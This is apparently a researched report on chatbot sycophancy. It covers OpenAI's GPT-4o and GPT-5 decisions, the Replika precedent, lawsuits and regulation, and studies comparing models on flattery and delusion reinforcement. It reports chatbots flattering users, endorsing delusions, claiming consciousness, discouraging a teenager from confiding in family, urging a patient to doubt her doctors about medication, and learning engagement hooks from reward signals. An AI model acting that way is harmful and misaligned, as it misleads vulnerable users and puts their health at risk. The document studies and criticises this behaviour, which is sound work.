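Pressure for engagement may also have affected how ChatGPT ended its answers. It had started using hooks such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…", and in mid-March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 to cut what it called "teaser-style phrasing", according to TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business*. A model trained on whether people keep talking, as Chai's reward models were, would learn such phrases quickly. A model with a faulty reward signal, as in the goblin case, might learn them too, and the phrases alone aren't enough to tell which happened here. A sycophancy test would miss them because they don't involve agreeing with the user.

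### The precedent at Replika

In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI supplied the language model behind Replika, an app that lets people create AI friends. Many users fell in love with theirs. When Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distressed customers wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings, Steven Adler, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His colleague Gretchen Krueger thought the arrangement was too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to choose. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. Krueger says the later harm to users "was foreseen".

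The events of August 2025 resembled an earlier episode at Replika. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Around the same time, Replika stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role-play. Users said their partners had turned cold overnight, and some grieved openly. In late March the company restored the old behaviour, but only for people who had joined before 1 February.

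Replika restored the old manner only to users who had joined before a certain date, and OpenAI only to paying subscribers. This placates the users most likely to leave and keeps newcomers or non-payers on the safer version, so the old manner survives in a group that can hardly grow. Replika took about seven weeks to reach this compromise and OpenAI about a day, though OpenAI only had to restore a finished model it had switched off the day before.

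The pressures on Replika and OpenAI differed. Replika had sold erotic role-play as a feature, so customers who had paid for it had an ordinary consumer complaint, whereas OpenAI had never sold GPT-4o's warmth as a feature. Replika was also under a regulator's order when it acted, and OpenAI was not when it launched GPT-5.

### Lawsuits, regulators and written rules

In August 2025, nineteen days after GPT-5's launch, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, filed the first wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT. Raine had begun talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working to make ChatGPT more supportive in a crisis.

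On 6 November two legal groups filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), a private Japanese case list that summarises the Associated Press's report. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. The claims treat sycophancy as a product defect, so a flattering model that helps a company retain users could also expose it to damages.

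More cases followed in 2026. *'Tell Everyone:' A Man Died by Suicide After Talking to ChatGPT* (Cole, 2026) reports that Austin Gordon died at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on the chatbot. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. Digital Trends reports at least 13 suits over alleged harm from GPT-4o by October 2026, but cautions that an association with long conversations doesn't establish what caused a death.

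The suit over Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy, is the closest of these to sycophancy as researchers define it. Her parents say that ChatGPT encouraged her to take less of her seizure medicine than her doctors advised. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over claims ChatGPT advised Amazon engineer* quotes ChatGPT telling her that physicians' recommendations came from risk aversion rather than concern for her best outcome. She distrusted her doctors, and the chatbot gave her reasons to. OpenAI has expressed sympathy and replied that she was using an older version and newer ones are better at spotting serious situations. If that older version was GPT-4o, she could use it only because OpenAI had brought it back.

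Lawsuits put pressure on a company more slowly than subscribers do. Raine's parents sued four months after his death, and eight months passed between Wan's death in February 2026 and the suit over it. No judge had considered the evidence in either case by the time the suit was filed. Altman answered the Reddit protest in a day. A company that responds equally to both kinds of pressure will therefore respond to demand first and correct for harm later.

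Governments have mostly sought information so far. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. It did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. California went further with a law on companion chatbots, signed that October and in force since January 2026. Operators must make clear that the companion is a machine when a reasonable person could be misled, maintain a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and remind children to take breaks. People injured by a violation can sue. The law does not limit how much a chatbot can agree with users, so a company could comply fully while its chatbot flatters every adult.

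State attorneys general have addressed the models' behaviour more directly. The attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI in September 2025 about deaths connected with chatbots. They were also reviewing the company's plan for a new for-profit structure, which gave their letter unusual weight. In December dozens of attorneys general asked OpenAI and other developers in a letter for safeguards against sycophantic and delusional output. CBS News reports that Florida has since sued OpenAI and Altman, and the Japanese list records a suit by eight states on 14 October 2026 alleging that ChatGPT harms children and that OpenAI misled their parents.

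OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) describes how work with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI later reported that it had consulted more than 260 experts and had added parental controls, a model that estimates a user's age, and principles for under-18s in its published Model Spec.

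The Model Spec's rule on flattery is older. Under the rule, as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), the assistant should be "a firm sounding board" when users want criticism, "rather than a sponge that doles out praise". The facts in an answer should also not depend on how the question is phrased. OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy when it released both HH and GPT-5, so the rule cannot explain why the two behaved so differently. The change between the releases was that staff tested for sycophancy and trained against it. For a model that nobody has yet tested, the main effect of a written rule is perhaps that critics and plaintiffs can hold the company to it.

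### Retirement, and old figures in new reports

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. Subscribers had been promised plenty of notice and may have expected longer. OpenAI said hardly anyone still used the model, and Altman had said from the beginning that the decision would depend on usage. But OpenAI had a large influence on that usage. It made GPT-5 and its successors the default, kept GPT-4o from free users, and continued to improve the newer models' manner, so the remaining 0.1% were people who went out of their way to use GPT-4o.

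Eight months later, several outlets reported that ChatGPT would soon become less sycophantic. PCWPlus' Hungarian article *Egy korszak véget ér* ("An era comes to an end") and UNN's Ukrainian summary of it, *Artificial intelligence is beginning to argue with humans*, present the fall from 14.5% to less than 6% as evidence. Those figures come from OpenAI's GPT-5 launch post, which was fourteen months old by then. The change they describe as upcoming had happened before OpenAI first removed GPT-4o.

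PCWPlus adds that, according to early measurements by OpenAI, excessive agreement in live use had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI claimed a cut of more than two-thirds. This claim probably rests on the live measurements, because the published test figures show only that the rate fell by at least 59%, and a two-thirds cut would put it below 4.8%. The live measurements would be more interesting because they concern what people actually ask, but they depend heavily on how OpenAI counted excessive agreement, which neither report explains.

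In October, OpenAI said it had consulted more than 80 licensed experts on a new benchmark, which covers everyday talk about relationships and stress as well as emergencies. It also said its newer models followed safety policy in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. At a 99% rate, a conversation of 50 replies would have a 39% chance of at least one failure if each reply failed independently. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower that chance, but a rate per response still makes a system seem safer than it is in long conversations.

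### Which pressure explains which decision

The first wrongful-death suit came after GPT-5's launch, so it cannot have caused the cut in sycophancy. Embarrassment over the events of April could have, and so could genuine concern about harm, since in June Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had presented colleagues with plans to protect vulnerable users. Altman's account of GPT-4o's return is easy to believe because he had little to gain by admitting that the company had misjudged its customers.

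| Decision | Reason OpenAI or its managers gave | Likeliest pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Less sycophantic GPT-5, August 2025 | The April update had been too flattering | Reputation and safety concerns, with some cost in user satisfaction |
| GPT-4o's return for subscribers, August 2025 | Users had asked for it | Demand |
| Warmer GPT-5, August 2025 | It had felt too formal | Demand |
| Training for conversations about distress, October 2025 | Better support for people in crisis | Legal and reputational risk, added to earlier safety work |
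| Growth target, October 2025 | Competition, and a chatbot that wasn't connecting | Demand, through fear of rivals |
| Friendlier personalities, October 2025 | Serious risks were now under control | Demand |
| GPT-4o's retirement, February 2026 | Few people still chose it | Cannot be told apart |
| Fewer teasers, March 2026 | The phrasing itself was the fault | Cannot be told apart |

OpenAI mostly followed user demand on ChatGPT's persona, but on sycophancy it mostly acted to reduce risk. It made ChatGPT warmer whenever users asked, and kept training it to agree less with delusions and mistakes. It could do both because warmth and agreement are partly separate traits. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rewarded agreement far more than a friendly tone. If the same holds for ChatGPT, OpenAI has been giving way on the trait that users reward less. The exception is GPT-4o's return,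 where OpenAI could not restore the warmth its subscribers missed without also restoring the agreement.

OpenAI's decision to retire the model is the hardest to explain. Low usage and a growing number of lawsuits were both reasons to retire it, and either would have been enough for a cautious company. If the model had had ten times the users and the same lawsuits, OpenAI's choice would have separated the two motives. The lawsuits may eventually reveal why OpenAI retired it, because American courts can make a company hand over its internal messages.

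## Comparisons of models across companies and over time

Researchers have now tested enough models side by side to check whether customers strongly favour sycophancy, and the results don't fit that idea well. If it were true, newer models at OpenAI and elsewhere would tend to be more sycophantic than older ones. Different companies' models would also end up about equally sycophantic, because any company whose chatbot agreed less would lose users until it changed course. Neither prediction is well supported.

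### Sixty messages to 54 models

To test whether the baseline chatbot in their user experiment resembled the ones companies sell, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 opening messages to 54 other models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral AI, Alibaba and xAI. There were two messages for each of the experiment's 30 decisions, one for a user leaning each way. For example, a user with $3 to share with a stranger leans toward sending a substantial amount in one message and little or nothing in the other. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, compared each reply with a list of arguments for both sides. Each tested model's score was the share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning.

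The paired messages keep a model from scoring highly just because one side has better arguments. A chatbot that always gives three arguments for sending money and one against scores 75% with the generous user and 25% with the other, which averages 50%. To average more, it has to change its arguments to suit the user.

All 54 models gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About two-thirds were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the version with an extra instruction to flatter. The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the rise has been small and not statistically significant (p = 0.136).

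Conlon and Schwardmann calculate that at this rate, models would take 10.1 years to become as sycophantic as the more sycophantic of their chatbots. This estimate is imprecise, since a p-value of 0.136 implies a 95% interval from a slight decline to a rise about 2.3 times as fast, at which models would get there in a little over four years. A rapid rise is therefore unlikely, but the survey can't rule out a slow one.

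### What the survey leaves out

The survey counts every model equally, however many people use it. Suppose half of all users talk to one model, and the company behind it makes it ten points more sycophantic. The average user's chatbot is then five points more sycophantic, but the average over 54 models rises by less than 0.2 points. The survey also covers only models that developers could still access in 2026. It almost certainly excludes HH, the most notorious sycophantic model, which OpenAI withdrew within days.

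Conlon and Schwardmann accessed the models through developer APIs and gave them all the same system prompt. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the instructions companies write for their own apps, which shape much of a chatbot's persona. The prompt also asked for friendly replies of about two sentences, which left little room for counterarguments. As a check, they collected replies from ChatGPT, which gives one data point from a consumer app.

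Few researchers test the apps. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* is an exception, with 56 conversations of 20 turns split between ChatGPT and the developer versions of its models. Its raters noted that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious in both the app and the developer version. This is some evidence that the two aren't wholly different products, though it comes from notes on individual conversations.

The scoring may also hide differences between models. In 24.4% of cases the judge found no listed argument on either side, and Conlon and Schwardmann set the score to 50%. If this happened equally often for two models, a true gap of ten points between them would appear as about 7.6. This rule may also explain why the earliest models look less sycophantic, because weaker models may write vaguer replies, which count as neutral.

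Four research assistants checked the judge on 160 conversations from the user experiment. On whether the chatbot had raised a particular argument, the judge matched the assistants 79% of the time, while the assistants matched one another 73% of the time. The judge matched them less closely on how agreeable the baseline chatbot was, giving an average of 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 9, with 5 as the middle, where the assistants gave 5.8. The extra flattering instruction raised the assistants' ratings by 1.2 points and the judge's by only 0.7. A judge that rates everything as fairly agreeable will tend to understate differences between models, so finding no trend in its agreement ratings is weaker evidence than finding none in the share of arguments.

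The last limit is that the survey scored first replies only. First replies are informative, since in the user experiment the chatbot did less to move people away from their initial leaning on tasks where its first replies were more supportive. But a model that starts well can still get worse later in the conversation. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) found that small models correctly criticised a delusional claim when they saw it alone. In conversation, they pushed back after a prompt to be honest, but within a few turns they were affirming the claim again. This was a small experiment, mostly on one model, but larger studies also find that long conversations matter.

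### Companies differ most on delusions

The best evidence against convergence comes from *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a study by the City University of New York and King's College London that tested five models on the same delusional conversation. The conversation dates from September 2025, a month after OpenAI introduced GPT-5 as its less sycophantic model. A researcher playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation, talked to GPT-5 in ChatGPT for 116 turns. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and begun helping Lee log evidence for his theory.

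The researchers then sent each of the five models 16 test messages from Lee. Each model received them with no earlier conversation, with the first 50 turns, or with all 116 turns, and the chatbot's side was presented as the model's own writing. Human raters scored the replies on ten aspects of risk and safety.

GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro came out as high-risk, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant as safe. The high-risk models tended to get worse as conversations grew longer, while the safer ones intervened more strongly. A test of only first replies would have shown a much smaller gap between the groups.

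Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds* describes how chatbots answered when Lee said that his reflection had done something wrong. GPT-4o suggested calling a paranormal investigator. Grok told him that a doppelgänger was probably haunting him, and recommended driving an iron nail through the mirror while reciting a psalm backward. Late in the long conversation, Claude pleaded with him to seek medical help. Gemini sometimes tried to protect Lee, but within his delusion, arguing against suicide on the grounds that he would "go offline".

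Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI released the four newer models between 18 November and 11 December 2025, while competing for many of the same customers, so comparing them is a good test of whether competition makes models behave alike. Only two of the four indulged Lee. Nicholls told Futurism that the difference came from "specific engineering and alignment choices". That seems right, since market pressure alone is unlikely to have produced opposite results in models released within a month of each other.

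The fifth model was the original GPT-4o from May 2024, which predates both GG and HH. Its poor result fits the reports that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices from early on. The study has not yet been peer reviewed, and it used only one fictional patient, Lee, who has one delusion.

### Real conversations and newer models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, from using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. The researchers chose 589 stretches of conversation, usually about 20 messages long, in which the chatbot had behaved badly. After each user message, they had the model under test write its own reply, then continued with the original transcript. GPT-5.1 judged the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic feelings or discouraging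 self-harm.

| Model | Replies with delusion-related behaviour |
|---|---|
| The original chatbots in the transcripts | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% |

The first row isn't a fair baseline because Moore and colleagues chose passages where the chatbot went wrong. GPT-4o did much better when it answered the same users again. The transcripts may also be harder for GPT-4o than for other models, since it wrote most of the earlier replies and may continue in the same style.

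Among OpenAI's models, the figure rose from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, stayed at about 50% with GPT-4.1 and then fell by more than two-thirds with GPT-5.4. The rate of sycophantic replies also rose and then fell, from about 21% to 35.5% and back to about 21%. This pattern looks more like a company that went too far and then corrected itself than a market that steadily pushed models toward flattery. Across all the models in the study, release date did not reliably predict behaviour.

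Moore and colleagues advise against comparing companies' trends over time because their models came out on different dates, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is much older than GPT-5.4. An OpenAI model also scored the test, and it might favour replies that resemble its own. But human raters in the study by Nicholls and colleagues put recent OpenAI models well ahead of Grok, so bias in the scoring is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

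The result for Grok 4.20 is surprising, because xAI's own tests had shown it agreeing with few false claims and rarely validating delusions. But Moore and colleagues tested the model without reasoning, in conversations that had already gone wrong. Grok 4.20 also had the highest rate of relationship-related behaviour in the study, at 53.4%. A model can evidently learn to correct a false claim about chemistry and still go along with a user's belief that it loves him.

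A chatbot that agrees with people less isn't necessarily safe for them. The small Qwen model was the least sycophantic model tested and rarely reinforced a delusion, but when the user talked of suicide or violence, it discouraged harm in only 5% of replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

The two studies differ on whether newer OpenAI models cope with long conversations. GPT-5.2 did better as Lee's story grew longer, but GPT-5.4 gave more delusional replies when earlier messages from the real transcripts were included. In the same tests, adding 350 messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Lee's story may have been easier to recognise as a crisis because the researchers designed it to escalate. Real conversations drift between topics, and the warning signs may be hundreds of messages back.

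OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers a newer model but does not measure sycophancy itself. The table shows its figures for the share of replies that broke the company's policy in long simulated conversations with users designed to provoke bad answers.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 18.2% | 2.4% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
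| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0% | 0.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.1% | 3.7% | 8.7% |

Most of the improvement came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and two of the three rates have since risen slightly. OpenAI says the latest rise in emotional reliance is not statistically significant, and that it saw no increase in bad answers when it tested the model on live users. It says it will investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The card lists no sycophancy test, although OpenAI had published such results for GPT-5 nine months earlier, so outsiders can't use it to compare the newer model's sycophancy with GPT-5's.

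### Whether the tests measure sycophancy

These studies count different things, and none directly measures whether people feel flattered. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure sycophancy and identifies five methods.

| Method | What the researchers do | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Describe the user and see whether the answer changes | A different answer may suit that user better |
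| Challenge | Ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | The model may just be unsure |
| Misleading words | Put a false hint in the question | The model may just be easily confused |
| Misleading images | Make a false claim about a picture | Poor vision gives the same result |
| Model as judge | Have another model rate the answers | The judge has biases of its own |

Batzner and colleagues point out that sycophancy is a human idea, meaning servile or insincere behaviour intended to win favour, yet none of the studies they reviewed asked people whether the answers seemed sycophantic. They recommend that researchers who don't ask this use a plainer term, such as "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment".

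Their complaint about comparability is well founded. Grok 4.20 improved greatly on a misleading-hint test but barely at all on a test with paired personas, so a single score can't measure every kind of sycophancy. Nicholls and colleagues cite research that separates overt praise from subtler mirroring of the user's worldview, and the two don't always occur together. The survey of 54 models mainly measures one-sided argument, which is different from both.

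Defining sycophancy by whether people perceive it would create a different problem. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the chatbot that took their side as objective or fair. By that standard it wasn't sycophantic, though it left them less willing to apologise. One-sided advice leaves the user with a less accurate view even when nobody notices the bias, so sycophancy as defined here doesn't depend on anyone perceiving it.

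Users can only punish flattery they notice, however, and they may reward flattery they don't. A test that measured both how one-sided an answer was and how flattering people found it would show which kinds of sycophancy the market can remove. Conlon and Schwardmann's data come close to such a test, because their assistants rated flattery directly. The assistants gave the baseline chatbot 5.4 out of 9, barely above neutral, although it favoured the user's side in its arguments, so many users would probably not have complained.

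### How selection can leave a trait unchanged

A flat trend in sycophancy could mean that the market has no effect on it, or that companies have already reached the level users prefer, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. Their suggestion fits the early history, in which sycophancy rose from the first models to those of 2024 and then levelled off. But the same pattern would appear if every company had adopted similar training methods at about the same time and then kept them.

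The spread between models can help to separate these explanations. Suppose each update changes a model's sycophancy by a random amount, with a standard deviation of four points, and that user feedback then removes a fraction k of the distance to the preferred level s*:

new level = old level + k × (s* − old level) + random change

If k is zero, the random changes accumulate, and after ten updates the standard deviation among models that started together is 4 × √10, or about 12.6 points. If k is one half, the standard deviation settles at 4 / √(1 − 0.5²), or about 4.6 points. The average stays flat in both cases, but companies stay close together only in the second. Conlon and Schwardmann test the trend in the average but not the spread, which they could calculate from the data they already have.

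Moore and colleagues' figures on delusions range from about 11% for GPT-5.4 mini to 70%, which rules out any strong pull toward a common level. These conversations are plausibly too rare to affect A/B tests, which would leave the outcome to each company's own training and testing. In everyday advice, by contrast, a slight lean toward the user can affect a large share of conversations and therefore the ratings. Market pressure may thus hold ordinary agreeableness roughly steady while having little influence on the worst cases.

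Opposing pressures could also produce a flat average. Users might push a company toward more agreement while lawsuits, business customers and its own safety staff push toward less. If so, the level of agreement should change when one of the pressures does, as it did at OpenAI. Its models became much less willing to endorse delusions after the scandal of April 2025 and the lawsuits that followed. Futurism reports that Google now faces similar lawsuits, so if legal pressure matters, later Gemini models should improve in the same way. If they don't, OpenAI's improvement probably owed more to choices its staff would have made anyway.

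Users also differ in how much agreement they want from a chatbot. If half want more and half want less, the market could support both a warm chatbot and a blunt one, each with loyal customers. Companies' models would then continue to behave differently because of what customers want. The comparisons so far can't distinguish this from companies making different choices that customers hardly notice.

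### Market success and disposition

Usage figures don't clearly show whether more sycophantic products attract more users. ChatGPT kept growing after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, which suggests that any loss from a less flattering default was smaller than other gains. But managers were worried enough about the new model's appeal to set a growth target, and nobody knows how many users ChatGPT would have had if GPT-4o had stayed in place.

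Google's Gemini, the main rival in that period, is a possible counterexample. It was gaining on ChatGPT in early December 2025, when Altman declared his code red, and Gemini 3 Pro was among the models that indulged Lee. But Google had just released a capable new model and could put it in front of people who already used its other products, which is a simpler explanation for its gains than customers preferring the more sycophantic chatbot. Hardly any of those users would have discussed a delusion with it.

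A company's reach can matter more to a chatbot's user numbers than any quality of the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a report that Meta AI had a billion monthly users by May 2025, a month after developers found the released Llama 4 Maverick disappointing. Meta builds its assistant into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so a large share of those users probably never chose it over a rival.

A model's capability is just as hard to separate from its disposition. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o by a much larger margin than they preferred the less sycophantic prompt. If a company's newest model is both more capable and blunter, as GPT-5.2 was on delusions, its sales will make bluntness look popular. Price also complicates these comparisons, since a free chatbot can grow quickly however it behaves.

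There are also too few companies for statistics to solve the problem. With the survey's eight companies, an analysis that related market share to sycophancy while controlling for capability, price and reach would have three degrees of freedom. The remaining correlation between sycophancy and market share would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so even a fairly strong effect would usually go undetected.

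Business customers are the most likely to pay for a chatbot that catches their mistakes, and Anthropic's record seems to fit that idea. Much of the traffic on its consumer site is technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 did well with Lee. But Anthropic built a sycophancy test in 2022, well before most of its customers arrived. Its models may be less sycophantic because of whom it sells to, or its training methods may have helped attract those customers.

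A single company could learn more from an experiment on its own users than from any comparison between companies. It would need to offer one model at one price with two dispositions, randomly assign each user to one for several months, and publish how many people in each group stayed and how many paid. ChatGPT's optional personalities are the closest existing product, but users choose their own, and all the personalities have to meet the same standard on sycophancy.
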